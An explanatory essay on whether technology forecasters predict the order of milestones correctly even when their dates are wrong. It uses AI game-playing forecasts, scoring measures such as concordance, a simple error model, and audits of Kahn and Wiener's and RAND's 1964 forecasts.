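# Do technology forecasters get the order right even when the dates are wrong?

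## What it means to get the order right and the dates wrong

Technology forecasting is the attempt to predict which machines and techniques people will invent, what these will be able to do, when they will arrive and how fast they will spread. Governments and companies have done it in an organised way since the Second World War, when, according to the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), the US government wanted to identify technologies of military importance. Anyone who puts dates on several future inventions also predicts the order in which they will arrive, often without saying so, and either prediction can be wrong while the other is right.

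Chess and Go are a clear example. On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, gave a talk written with his colleague Allen Newell and published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. They predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took almost forty, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In *The Mystery of Go*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) compared chess with Go, the East Asian game of surrounding territory with stones. He argued that a program that played Go reasonably well would be "even more difficult" to write than one for chess, because good play in Go depends more on judgment. He gave no date, but others did after Deep Blue's win. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, said in 1997 that it might be a hundred years or more before a computer beat humans at Go,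 according to Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*. David Levy, who had worked on game-playing programs for most of his life, wrote in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that he expected a program to reach world-champion level at Go in about 2035. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016.

Chess took four times as long as Simon and Newell predicted, Go took about a fifth of the time Hut predicted, and the order Good predicted was correct. No one person made all these forecasts, but Good comes closest to being right about order and wrong about dates. According to Muehlhauser's (2016) review of early AI predictions, Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion in science by 1978.

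### Milestones, and when they count as reached

A *milestone* is a stated achievement whose date people can forecast and later check. Its wording can change how accurate a forecast looks. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes Simon and Newell's prediction, which was about the world chess championship. An encyclopedia entry, *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, retells it as a computer beating a grandmaster. That is easier, and programs did it years before one beat the world champion in 1997. Scoring the forecast from this retelling would make Simon and Newell look less wrong than they were.

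The date of an AI milestone can also mean either when somebody *could* build a system to do the task or when people actually use one. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and told them that a task was *feasible* once one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in under a year, whether or not any laboratory wanted to. *Deployed* is a much more demanding standard, since the system must be in ordinary use. Another survey of researchers, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used a standard between the two, asking when milestones would be "achieved and made public".

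These are three different dates for what sounds like one event, and feasibility is hard to check because nobody can observe it directly. In practice a scorer waits for a public demonstration, which comes after the task became feasible, sometimes long after if no laboratory tried it sooner. Scoring feasibility forecasts by demonstrations therefore makes them look somewhat too early. It can also change the order if laboratories rushed to demonstrate one task and neglected another that was just as easy.

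Members of a group disagree, so their answers have to be combined into one year. The *median forecast* is the year by which the group's combined forecast gives the milestone a 50% chance. In the Delphi method, a way of polling experts in anonymous rounds that the RAND Corporation developed for the US Air Force, it is the middle answer. Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, averaged all the curves, and took the year at which the average curve reached 50%.

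The form of a survey question alone can double the forecast time to a milestone, and more insight into AI would not remove that effect. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and gave the other half the years and asked for the chances. For machines that outperform people at every task, the first group put the 50% chance 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

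Lastly, some milestones will not have been reached by the day of scoring. These *unresolved milestones* count as later than every milestone already reached.

### Scoring the dates

*Date accuracy* is how close the forecast dates are to the real ones. The obvious score is the average number of years between the two, ignoring whether each forecast was early or late. Medical statisticians face the same task when they predict how long patients will live. Haider, Hoehn and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions*, measure the error from the predicted median, and they average absolute errors instead of squared ones so that a few extreme cases do not dominate the score. They also point out that nobody should expect a score of zero. A forecaster who gives a milestone an even chance of arriving by 2040 also gives an even chance that it will arrive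 later or never, so an error of some years does not by itself make the forecast bad.

Years are a poor unit for comparing forecasts of different lengths, though, because a ten-year miss is much worse for a five-year forecast than for an eighty-year one. The error can instead be measured as a ratio, dividing the longer of the forecast and actual times by the shorter. A forecast of 10 years for something that takes 20 is off by a factor of 2, and so is a forecast of 20 years for something that takes 10. Simon described his own error on chess this way, as a factor of 4. To average several factors, one multiplies them together and takes the corresponding root (the cube root for three milestones), which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms. Both times have to be measured from the day of the forecast, so the date of that 1957 talk matters. It also helps to record the direction of each miss,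 since this kind of average doesn't distinguish Simon's forecast, which was too early, from Hut's, which was too late.

A milestone that has not yet been reached gives only partial information about dates. If a forecaster said 10 years and 25 have passed, the error is at least 15 years, and the actual wait is at least 2.5 times the forecast. If the forecaster said 40 years, the forecast can't be scored yet. Dropping unreached milestones is misleading because the ones that remain are those that arrived soonest, so forecasters who were too optimistic will look more accurate than they were.

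Some forecasters give a probability that a milestone will arrive by a set date. The usual grade for these forecasts is the Brier score, which *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced for weather forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect record scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Because the score depends on both how well the forecaster ranked the milestones and how good the probabilities were, it cannot separate errors in order from errors in dates.

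### Scoring the order

*Order accuracy* is how closely the forecast sequence matches the actual one, whatever the dates. *Concordance* measures this as the share of milestone pairs in which the milestone forecast to come first did come first. A score of 1 means the order was perfect, 0.5 is the average score for random guessing, and 0 means the order was exactly reversed. The measure comes from medicine, where doctors use it to check whether a model can tell which of two patients is in more danger.

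Many studies instead report Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. If a forecaster got *c* pairs right and *d* pairs wrong out of *N*, concordance is *c*/*N* and tau is (*c* − *d*)/*N*. When there are no ties, *d* = *N* − *c*, so tau is twice the concordance minus one. A concordance of 0.75 is then a tau of 0.5, and guessing gives a tau of 0 on average.

Therneau and Atkinson (2024), in *Concordance*, set out the usual rule for ties. The rule excludes pairs of milestones that arrived at the same time, because neither order is right. If the forecaster gave two milestones the same date but they arrived at different times, the pair scores half a point, the average for a random guess. Both kinds of tie are common with technology, because forecasters like round numbers and historians often record only a year.

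For unresolved milestones, the rule follows from the definition. If only one milestone in a pair has been reached, it came first, so the pair counts. If neither has been reached, the pair is dropped because nobody knows yet which will come first. Medical studies are harder to score because patients leave on different days, whereas all the milestones on a list are followed until the same day. In *The C-index Multiverse*, Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2025) ran different statistical packages on the same data and got different concordances. The handling of ties and unresolved cases was among the main causes, so a concordance is hard to interpret without the rule used to calculate it.

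Concordance has limits even when everyone agrees on the rule. It ignores the size of the gaps, so two milestones a month apart count as much as two that are thirty years apart. Easy pairs also inflate it. Therneau and Atkinson remark that a medical score between 0.5 and 0.55 is unimpressive because someone with almost no training could get it by spotting the obvious cases and tossing a coin for the rest. Similarly, a computer that can beat the world champion can beat a club player, so a forecaster who lists both milestones gets that pair right automatically. Short lists prove little because they are easy to order correctly by chance. Three milestones have only six possible orders, so a guesser gets a perfect score one time in six. With five milestones, it is one time in 120.

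### Three milestones and two forecasters

One forecaster can do better than another on order but worse on dates. In an invented example, three milestones arrive 12, 30 and 45 years after two people make their forecasts. Forecaster A, who gets the order right, predicted 5, 10 and 20 years. Forecaster B, who reverses the last two milestones but is closer on every date, predicted 12, 40 and 35.

| | Outcome | A's forecast | A's error | B's forecast | B's error |
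|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First milestone | 12 years | 5 | 7 years, factor 2.4 | 12 | none |
| Second milestone | 30 years | 10 | 20 years, factor 3.0 | 40 | 10 years, factor 1.33 |
| Third milestone | 45 years | 20 | 25 years, factor 2.25 | 35 | 10 years, factor 1.29 |
| Average error | | | 17.3 years, factor 2.5 | | 6.7 years, factor 1.2 |
| Concordance | | | 3 of 3 pairs, 1.0 | | 2 of 3 pairs, 0.67 |
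| Kendall's tau | | | 1.0 | | 0.33 |

On dates B wins easily. On order A is perfect, and B has the second and third milestones the wrong way round.

Suppose someone scores the forecasts at year 20, when only the first milestone has arrived. The pair made up of the second and third milestones drops out because neither has arrived. Both forecasters have the other two pairs right, so A and B each have a concordance of 1. A's dates already look bad because the second milestone is ten years overdue, while none of B's predictions has yet proved false. The mistake in B's order will not show until year 30. Scores taken soon after a forecast mostly test whether the forecaster picked the early arrivals, and give little information about the order of the late ones.

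### Why the difference matters for AI

The National Research Council suggests judging a technology forecast by whether people who relied on it made better decisions than they would have without it. By that standard, neither A nor B is simply the better forecaster.

Suppose a government wants safeguards ready before each of three AI capabilities arrives. If it trusts A, it prepares for them in the right order but far too early. The safeguards for the third capability are ready at year 20 and sit unused for 25 years, which wastes money and probably hurts the government's credibility. If it trusts B, its spending is better timed, but it prepares for the third capability before the second. When the second arrives at year 30, ten years before B expected it, its safeguards may not exist. Which mistake is worse depends on how much harm comes from having safeguards too early compared with not having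 them in time.

Smaller decisions also differ in whether they need accurate dates or only the right order. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, but thought it would take 17 years for machines to be able to wire a new house. A school-leaver choosing between web development and electrical work can use that order even if both dates are badly off, but a college deciding how many electricians to train in 2035 needs a reasonably accurate date for the wiring.

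Getting the order right can also help correct the dates. When the first milestone arrives at year 12, we learn that A's forecast of 5 was too short by a factor of 2.4. Multiplying A's other two forecasts by 2.4 gives 24 and 48 years, which are closer than B's to the outcomes of 30 and 45. This depends on A having been wrong by roughly the same factor every time, and real forecasts may not follow that pattern. In 1997, a planner who noticed that chess had taken four times as long as Simon and Newell expected, and who multiplied Hut's hundred years for Go by four, would have predicted the year 2397, which was far too late.

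## Why the order can survive when the dates fail, and when it cannot

A small model separates the error shared by all of a forecaster's dates, which a single factor can correct, from the errors specific to each date. It also gives the probability that a forecast order will hold.

### Pace and difficulty

Suppose the wait for a milestone depends on how fast the whole field is moving and on how hard that milestone is. If *T* is the wait in years, the model is

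log *T* = *p* + *d*

where *p* is a pace term, the same for every milestone on the list, and *d* is the difficulty of this one. (Logarithms here are natural ones.) The forecaster has to estimate both and gets both somewhat wrong, so the forecast wait *F* is

log *F* = (*p* + *e*) + (*d* + *u*)

The *shared pace error*, *e*, makes every date too early or too late by the same factor. The *item error*, *u*, belongs to one milestone, which was harder or easier than the others to a degree the forecaster missed. Subtracting the forecast for milestone 1 from the forecast for milestone 2 gives

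log *F*₂ − log *F*₁ = (*d*₂ − *d*₁) + (*u*₂ − *u*₁)

Both *p* and *e* cancel, leaving the true difference in difficulty, which decides the real order, plus the difference between the two item errors. If the item errors are zero, the order is right however large *e* is. Someone who forecasts 5, 10 and 20 years for milestones that take 15, 30 and 60 is wrong by a factor of 3 every time but still has a concordance of 1.

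The factor doesn't have to be constant. If a field reaches the easier milestones on its way to the harder ones, a funding boom or a decade of little progress changes the dates but not the order.

So forecasts of order should be more accurate than forecasts of dates wherever people judge difficulty better than pace. A *relative-difficulty judgment* is a judgment that one task is harder for machines than another, with no date attached, like Good's comparison of Go with chess. There is some evidence from engineering that people are better at these judgments. According to *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, experts forecast costs poorly but can reliably rate a design's complexity and how much customising it needs. Sievert and colleagues (2024) turned such ratings into cost forecasts for onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, and the forecast ranges overlapped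 83–100% with actual costs. But they ran this check afterwards, so the raters could have known how the three technologies had turned out.

Complexity explains only part of how difficult a technology is to improve. *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (Magee, 2016) used the wording of patents to estimate how far a change to one component forces changes to others. Across 27 technologies, those with fewer such interactions improved faster. The correlation was 0.56, which accounts for a little under a third of the variation in improvement rates.

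### The chance that a forecast order holds

Let the item errors be independent and normally distributed with standard deviation *s* in log years. With *s* = 0.5, about two thirds of item errors are within a factor of 1.65, and with *s* = 1 they are within a factor of 2.7. The difference between two such errors has standard deviation *s*√2. Assume also a flat prior, meaning that before seeing the forecast we have no idea which milestone is harder or by how much. The chance that the milestone forecast first does come first is then

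Φ(*g* / (*s*√2))

Here *g* is the logarithm of the ratio of the two forecasts, and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. For forecasts of 5 and 10 years, *g* is log 2, or 0.69. With *s* = 0.5, the divisor is 0.71, so the quotient is 0.98 and Φ(0.98) is about 84%.

| Forecasts | Ratio | Chance of right order, *s* = 0.5 | Chance of right order, *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
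| 8 and 10 years | 1.25 | 62% | 56% |
| 5 and 10 years | 2 | 84% | 69% |
| 5 and 20 years | 4 | 98% | 84% |

Only the ratio of the two forecasts matters, so forecasts of 20 and 40 years are as good a guide to order as forecasts of 5 and 10. The formula does not include the size of the shared pace error.

The flat prior favors the forecaster. If the milestones on a list are similar in difficulty, a large gap between forecasts is more likely to be a mistake. If true difficulties vary across the list with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same as the item errors, the 84% falls to about 76%.

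### How large the errors are

The best measurements of forecast error come from the costs of ordinary products. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) took 53 technologies, from milk and beer to transistors and solar panels, and made forecasts from many past dates. Each time they extended the trend of the previous few years and compared the result with what happened. The errors came from yearly shocks, which accumulate, and from the trend itself, which is slightly wrong when estimated from a short record. The trend error matters more at longer range because its contribution to the squared error grows with the square of the horizon.

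Dividing these cost errors by the yearly rate of improvement turns them roughly into errors in dates. If solar panels get 10% cheaper every year, a price 10% above the forecast means a delay of about a year. The results below use Farmer and Lafond's formula and estimates for a cost target that the trend would reach in 20 years.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Yearly noise in log cost | Typical error in the 20-year date |
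|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | about 4 years |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | about 12 years |
| Aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | about 30 years |

Fast-improving technologies have noisier costs but more predictable dates, because they reach any given cost level quickly. The errors are about 0.2, 0.6 and 1.5 times the 20-year wait. The values of 0.5 and 1 for *s* are therefore realistic, though a little high for solar, because these errors combine the shared part and the item part, and *s* should cover only the item part.

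Distinguishing a shared error in pace from errors specific to one technology requires forecasts for several technologies. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested forecasts made in various past years for the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. Both experts and trend formulas underestimated progress in almost all six, which Meng and colleagues attributed to policies and market forces that changed the whole energy sector. That looks like a shared error in pace, which would do little harm to a ranking of the six.

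Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, used the early part of a technology's spread to predict when it would reach 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% of its final level. When he used the first 2.5% of the spread, the median prediction was 4.7 years too late for the 25% level and 12.1 years too late for the 90% level. When he used the first 10%, it was still too late at every level, but by less. He made these predictions knowing the final level, which no real forecaster does.

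The direction of the shared error is hard to predict. Wagenvoort's technologies spread faster than predicted, and the six energy technologies got cheaper faster than predicted. But Farmer and Lafond found that progress was slightly slower than the trend at horizons beyond about eleven years.

Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three. A ranking of energy sources by cost would have survived if every source had overrun by the same factor, but the error was confined to nuclear power. Meanwhile, the price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013.

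These errors all come from forecasts of products that already existed and had a price history. Someone who forecasts an AI milestone usually has neither, so *s* is probably larger. People's stated uncertainty isn't a safe guide to *s*. Meng and colleagues found that experts' ranges contained the true cost much less often than ranges from trend formulas did. Ranges from formulas can also be too narrow. Wagenvoort used the first 10% of a technology's spread to predict the year it would reach half its final level. Before he widened his ranges, the ones that should have contained the true year 68% of the time did so 33% of the time.

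### Bunched forecasts and nested milestones

Forecast dates can be so close together that their order means very little. Suppose a forecaster with *s* = 0.5 predicts that five milestones will be reached in 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 years. Averaging the formula over the ten pairs gives an expected concordance of 0.61. With the same *s* and forecasts of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 years, the expected concordance is 0.94. A difference in concordance between two forecasters who worked from different lists therefore mostly reflects the lists.

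Real technologies' improvement rates are quite bunched. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) covers 1,757 technologies and estimates that over 60% of them improve by less than 12.5% a year and over 82% by less than 25%. It is easy to guess that computer memory will improve faster than industrial chemicals, but much harder to rank the chemicals against each other.

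*Nested milestones* cause the opposite problem, because one cannot be reached without the other. Beating the world champion, for example, implies being able to beat a club player. Wagenvoort's levels are nested too, so his predictions could be twelve years late and still have a perfect order within each technology. If three milestones on a list of five are nested in one another, a forecaster gets three of the ten pairs right automatically, and guessing the other seven gives an average score of 0.65 instead of 0.5. Leaving such pairs out of the score fixes this.

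### New methods and new money

The formula assumes that item errors are independent, and they often aren't. Way, Lafond and colleagues (2017), in *Wright meets Markowitz*, point out that one innovation can cut the cost of two technologies at once. Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, looked for links between technologies in nearly ten million US patents granted between 1836 and 2017. They used citations to identify which fields each one draws on, and found that a field tends to grow quickly when its sources do. Taking these links into account improved forecasts of patenting by 20% on average.

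In the model, adding an error shared by all the milestones in one field affects the order only of milestones from different fields. If this error has standard deviation 1 and *s* stays at 0.5, forecasts of 5 and 10 years for two milestones in the same field are still in the right order 84% of the time, because the field error cancels, just as the pace error did. For milestones in different fields it doesn't cancel, and the chance drops to 67%.

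Field errors also reverse many pairs together. A forecaster might put three robot tasks ahead of three language tasks. If one new method then brings all the language tasks forward, as large language models did for a good deal of writing and programming, nine of the fifteen pairs can be wrong at once. Concordance is then 0.4, worse than guessing, even if the order within each group is perfect. A forecaster who happens to guess which field will jump gets the same nine pairs right through one piece of luck. The fifteen pairs are therefore weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most of them depend on a single event.

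Funding can also change the order, and it partly follows forecasts. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, mention an argument that costs fall as production rises because companies that expect to make more of something spend more on research into it. If investors back whichever milestone forecasters call close, the forecast order may come true even if forecasters misjudged which milestone was easier. If investors instead back a distant milestone because it is worth more, it may be reached before an easier one that nobody wants to fund.

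Pichler and colleagues give an example with two linked fields. In the first, research effort grows by 2% a year and knowledge by 2.75%. In the second, research effort grows by 5% and knowledge by 4.25%. If research effort in the first field grows by 4% a year instead, their equations give knowledge growth of 4.25% in the first field and 4.75% in the second. The extra research removes two thirds of the second field's lead in growth, though it also speeds up the second field a little.

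It is unclear how far spending can reorder technologies in practice. Under Moore's law, generalized from computer chips, costs fall with time whatever anyone does. Under Wright's law, they fall with the total amount produced, so whoever pays for production can choose what improves. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both laws on 62 technologies and found their forecasts almost equally accurate, because production usually grows at a steady percentage rate, which makes the two laws give nearly the same answers. These records therefore can't settle whether a large shift of money, the kind that matters for AI, would change the order.

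### Milestones that never arrived

Leaving out unresolved milestones can make a forecaster's order, as well as the dates, look more accurate than it is. Suppose someone forecasts five milestones, and the last four have arrived in the predicted order but the first has not. The forecaster ordered six of the ten pairs correctly if the missing milestone is counted as later than the rest, but six out of six if it is left out.

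The technology-trend studies have a version of this problem. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) report that forecasts of how far a technology will spread are typically within a factor of two, even decades ahead. They tested this on 120 mature technologies. According to Wagenvoort's thesis, they selected these from 1,362 data series, keeping only technologies close to their final level, and he acknowledges that this favours technologies that succeeded. His method did much worse on nuclear power, which he tested separately. Using data up to 1974, it gives a median forecast for 2024 of about 11,000 terawatt-hours of useful energy, more than four times the actual amount.

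## Audits of technology forecasts made between 1964 and the 1990s

Old lists of forecasts mostly avoid this selection problem because they were published before anyone knew which technologies would succeed, so they still include the failures. Several teams have since counted those failures, but they scored whether each forecast came true, and sometimes when, not whether the technologies arrived in the predicted order.

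### How often the forecasts came true

*The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and they judged fewer than half good and timely. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% had an average rating high enough to count as accurate. Pervasive business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes received the highest ratings, while human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the lowest rated. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on the list, so Muehlhauser thinks they were hugely overconfident.

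Albright's ratings can't show whether Kahn and Wiener had the order right, because all 100 forecasts have the same deadline. Every pair of forecasts is tied, so the concordance is 0.5 whatever happened. Kahn and Wiener also listed 25 possibilities they thought less likely. Comparing the two lists would at least test that crude ranking, but Albright's panel rated only the 100.

Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018) has the same problem of a single target date. They checked forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and found an average accuracy of 0.76. This figure isn't comparable with Kahn and Wiener's 45%, because it is an average of accuracy scores rather than the share of forecasts that came true.

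Two other audits did record years. Analysts at the Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became Bryce Space and Technology, checked about 300 technology forecasts for the US Department of Defense. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) reports that quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates, while experts produced the most forecasts that came true. This fits the idea that people judge difficulty better than pace, although someone can know that two things will happen without knowing which will come first.

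The firm then did a larger audit for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, collected forecasts from 16 documents, on population and the economy as well as technology. All looked at least ten years ahead, and Mullins established what had happened for 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the forecast wait, so a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. Technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time. Forecasts by expert panels succeeded 10 times in 61 (16%), which is worse than the 21% that Mullins estimated for random guessing. The test showed only that this shortfall could be due to chance, but Mullins lists as a key finding that every method beat guessing.

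| Audit | Forecasts checked | Who judged | Result | Can it speak to order? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 for 2000 | Panel of eight experts | About 45% accurate | No, one shared deadline |
| Kott and Perconti | 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 | Expert assessors | Average accuracy 0.76 | No, one shared target year |
| Fye and colleagues | About 300 technology forecasts | Consultancy's analysts | Quantitative methods best on dates | In principle, but they did not score it |
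| Mullins | 435 forecasts at least ten years ahead | Consultancy's analysts | About 35% within 30% of the forecast wait | Yes, from the spreadsheet of outcomes |

### Why these audits teach so little

Muehlhauser commissioned the Mullins audit and was disappointed by it. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* he gives seven reasons why past forecasts are hard to learn from. Many are too vague to judge, such as a 1964 prediction that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Others are precise, but nobody has the data to check them. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were. There is usually no baseline, so a forecaster who predicted only easy things looks good. Forecasters had little incentive to be accurate, since the people who ran the best-known exercises seem never to have checked their results. Few studies can show why one method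 did better than another. And the old exercises may not resemble the forecasts that a grantmaker needs today.

He also faults Mullins for treating every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast said that NASA's deep-space stations would have a certain set of antennas in 1985. They did, but the antennas had been in place since 1972, so the audit recorded a failure with an error of 13 years.

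Some of these objections matter less for judging order, because concordance does not require forecasters to state their confidence and has its own baseline. Vagueness matters more, because a doubtful date for one milestone affects every pair that includes it.

Comparisons between broad fields also hold up fairly well, because the same judges apply the same scale to each field. Albright sorted Kahn and Wiener's list into nine fields. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, and no other field did better than 50%. If we pair each computing forecast with each forecast from a field where half came true, only the computing forecast had come true by the deadline in 40% of the pairs, and only the other one had in 10%. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest. Kott and Perconti found that forecasts about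 technologies that gather and process information were more accurate than forecasts about technologies that have physical effects.

Part of the gap may come from wording, since a forecast of "pervasive business use of computers" is easier to satisfy than one of human hibernation. Even if the gap is real, it doesn't show that Kahn and Wiener foresaw the order. They gave every field the same deadline and the computing forecasts came true first, which is a field error in the model above.

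### How RAND made its 1964 list

The best old list of forecasts for testing order comes from the RAND paper *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), which used RAND's Delphi method to forecast up to fifty years ahead. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. About half of the 82 worked for or advised RAND. Gordon and Helmer divided them into six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart and never met, so that nobody would defer to a famous colleague or defend a position just because they had taken it in public.

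The science panel, for example, answered four questionnaires. In the first, the experts named inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within fifty years, and Gordon and Helmer cut the list to 49 items. In the second, each expert divided the probability of each item among several periods. Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which each expert gave an item an even chance, and used the median of these years as the panel's forecast. In the third, they reported where the panel agreed and asked people who differed to explain themselves. In the fourth, they passed on some of the reasons and asked the experts again. By the end, the range that held the middle half of the answers had typically shrunk to five eighths of its original width.

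Successive rounds could reverse the order of two forecasts as well as narrow the range of answers. In the second questionnaire, the panel's median date was 1993 for chemical control of heredity and 2050 for popular use of drugs that change personality. In the third, both medians were 2000. In the fourth, the median for the drugs was 1983 and the median for heredity was still 2000. Gordon and Helmer reworded both items between rounds, and the panel's membership changed, so it isn't clear how much of the shift came from panelists changing their minds.

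The answers behind even the final medians varied widely. On average, the middle half of the answers spanned as many years as the forecast looked ahead. For an item expected in 2000, 36 years ahead, the middle half ran from about 1988 to 2024. The order of two items with medians a few years apart therefore means little.

### Six computing forecasts

A published chart compares six of the panels' computing forecasts with the years in which the technologies arrived. The chart's median dates are consistent with the RAND report, which gives 1974 for air traffic control and lists the others in the same order. The last column of the table below shows the actual wait from 1964 divided by the forecast wait.

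| Milestone | RAND median | Arrival | Actual wait ÷ forecast wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated language translators | 1972 | 2015 | 6.4 |
| Automated air traffic control | 1974 | 1980 | 1.6 |
| Direct links from stores to banks | 1974 | 1985 | 2.1 |
| Automatic libraries | 1976 | 1995 | 2.6 |
| Automated looking up of legal information | 1978 | 1995 | 2.2 |
| Central data storage with wide access | 1980 | 2000 | 2.3 |

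Two of the 15 pairs are ties, one in the forecasts and one in the outcomes. Of the other 13, the panels had eight in the right order, a concordance of 0.62, or 0.61 if the tied forecast gets half a point. All five mistakes involve translators, which the experts expected first but which came last, because good translation depended on programs that learn from large amounts of text. Without translators, all eight untied pairs are in the right order. The other five forecasts were all too early, by factors between 1.6 and 2.6, so the panels seem to have overestimated the pace of all five developments by a factor of about 2. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), a short RAND article, correctly counts translators among the predictions that came true, but they arrived about four decades later than forecast.

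The translator mistake also depends partly on which panel we use. The 1972 date comes from the science panel, which forecast "automated language translators" without saying how good they had to be. The automation panel forecast a translator with correct grammar, and listed it after legal look-up and before a milestone it expected in 1979. The chart's date of 2015 fits this harder version better, and with the automation panel's forecast 12 of the 13 pairs are in the right order. Choosing the panel afterwards is a bit convenient, but it shows that the same body of experts, in the same year, could be badly wrong or nearly perfect about the order depending on whether the translator needed correct grammar.

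The result is just as sensitive to the outcome dates. All six end in 0 or 5, which suggests that they are rough. Mullins dates automatic libraries to 1971, when a few sites could search bibliographic databases online. Lawyers could search American case law by computer from 1973, when the Lexis service opened. With these two dates and the science panel's forecast for translators, only five of 14 pairs are in the right order. The chart's dates are closer to when the technologies were deployed, while the earlier dates are closer to when they became feasible. Mixing the two standards can change whether a forecast order appears correct.

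### The longer lists and the milestones nobody reached

The chart contains only technologies that arrived. For a wider test, we can use the chapters in which Gordon and Helmer summarised the world their experts expected in 1984 and in 2000. Of the forecasts Mullins checked from these chapters, 26 concern technologies that did not exist in 1964, 13 from each chapter. By 2018, five of the 13 technologies expected by 1984 had arrived, compared with two of the 13 expected by 2000.

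If we pair each item on the 1984 list with each item on the 2000 list, and apply the usual rule for unresolved milestones, 62 of 80 comparable pairs (0.78) are in the right order. One of the two items on the 2000 list that have arrived is regional weather control. Mullins dates it to a Texas rain-making programme of 1971, but scientists still dispute whether such programmes work. Without weather control, the figure is 0.88.

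The score has also dropped since the audit. In late 2023, British and American regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, which arguably fulfils a forecast for 2000 that hereditary defects would be correctable. Eight technologies that the experts expected by 1984 had still not arrived, so the treatment adds eight pairs in the wrong order and lowers the score to 62 of 88, or 0.70 (with weather control included). Large language models may also count as the "sophisticated teaching machines" expected by 1984 and the "high-IQ machines" expected by 2000, but this count treats both as not yet reached.

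The years in Mullins's audit are less useful for scoring the RAND dates. Mullins took 1984 as the forecast date for everything in the 1984 chapter, including a global system of communication satellites. That system was complete in 1969, so Mullins scored the forecast as 15 years too late. But the space panel's median was 1968, only one year off. Mullins reports that expert forecasts that came true did so about six years earlier than forecast on average, and nearly all of these forecasts come from RAND. At least part of that apparent pessimism comes from using the wrong dates.

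Five of the eight missing items from the 1984 chapter are about space. The space panel's own list is useful for seeing what went wrong because it is usually clear whether a space milestone, such as a crewed landing on Mars, has been reached. These 15 milestones are in the order the panel expected and exclude items whose outcomes are debatable.

| Milestone, in forecast order | Arrival |
|---|---|
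| Soviet rendezvous in orbit | 1967 |
| US rendezvous in orbit | 1965 |
| Soviet crewed flight past the Moon | Not reached |
| Global communication satellites | 1969 |
| US crewed flight past the Moon | 1968 |
| Crewed Moon landing | 1969 |
| Nuclear rocket with a solid core | Not reached |
| Two people on the Moon for a month | Not reached |
| Reusable, manoeuvrable orbiting spacecraft | 1981 |
| Crewed flights past Mars and Venus | Not reached |
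| Permanent base on the Moon | Not reached |
| Crewed Mars landing | Not reached |
| Probe leaves the solar system | 2012 |
| Rocket fuel made on the Moon | Not reached |
| Commercial passenger travel by ballistic rocket | Not reached |

The panel put 62 of 76 comparable pairs in the right order, a concordance of 0.82. That is much better than guessing, but most of the advantage comes from the first six milestones, all of which, except the Soviet flight past the Moon, happened within about five years of the forecast. Gordon and Helmer attributed the experts' close agreement on near-term space events to the firm timetable that already existed. For the nine milestones after the Moon landing, only eight of 15 comparable pairs were in the right order, or 0.53, about what guessing would give.

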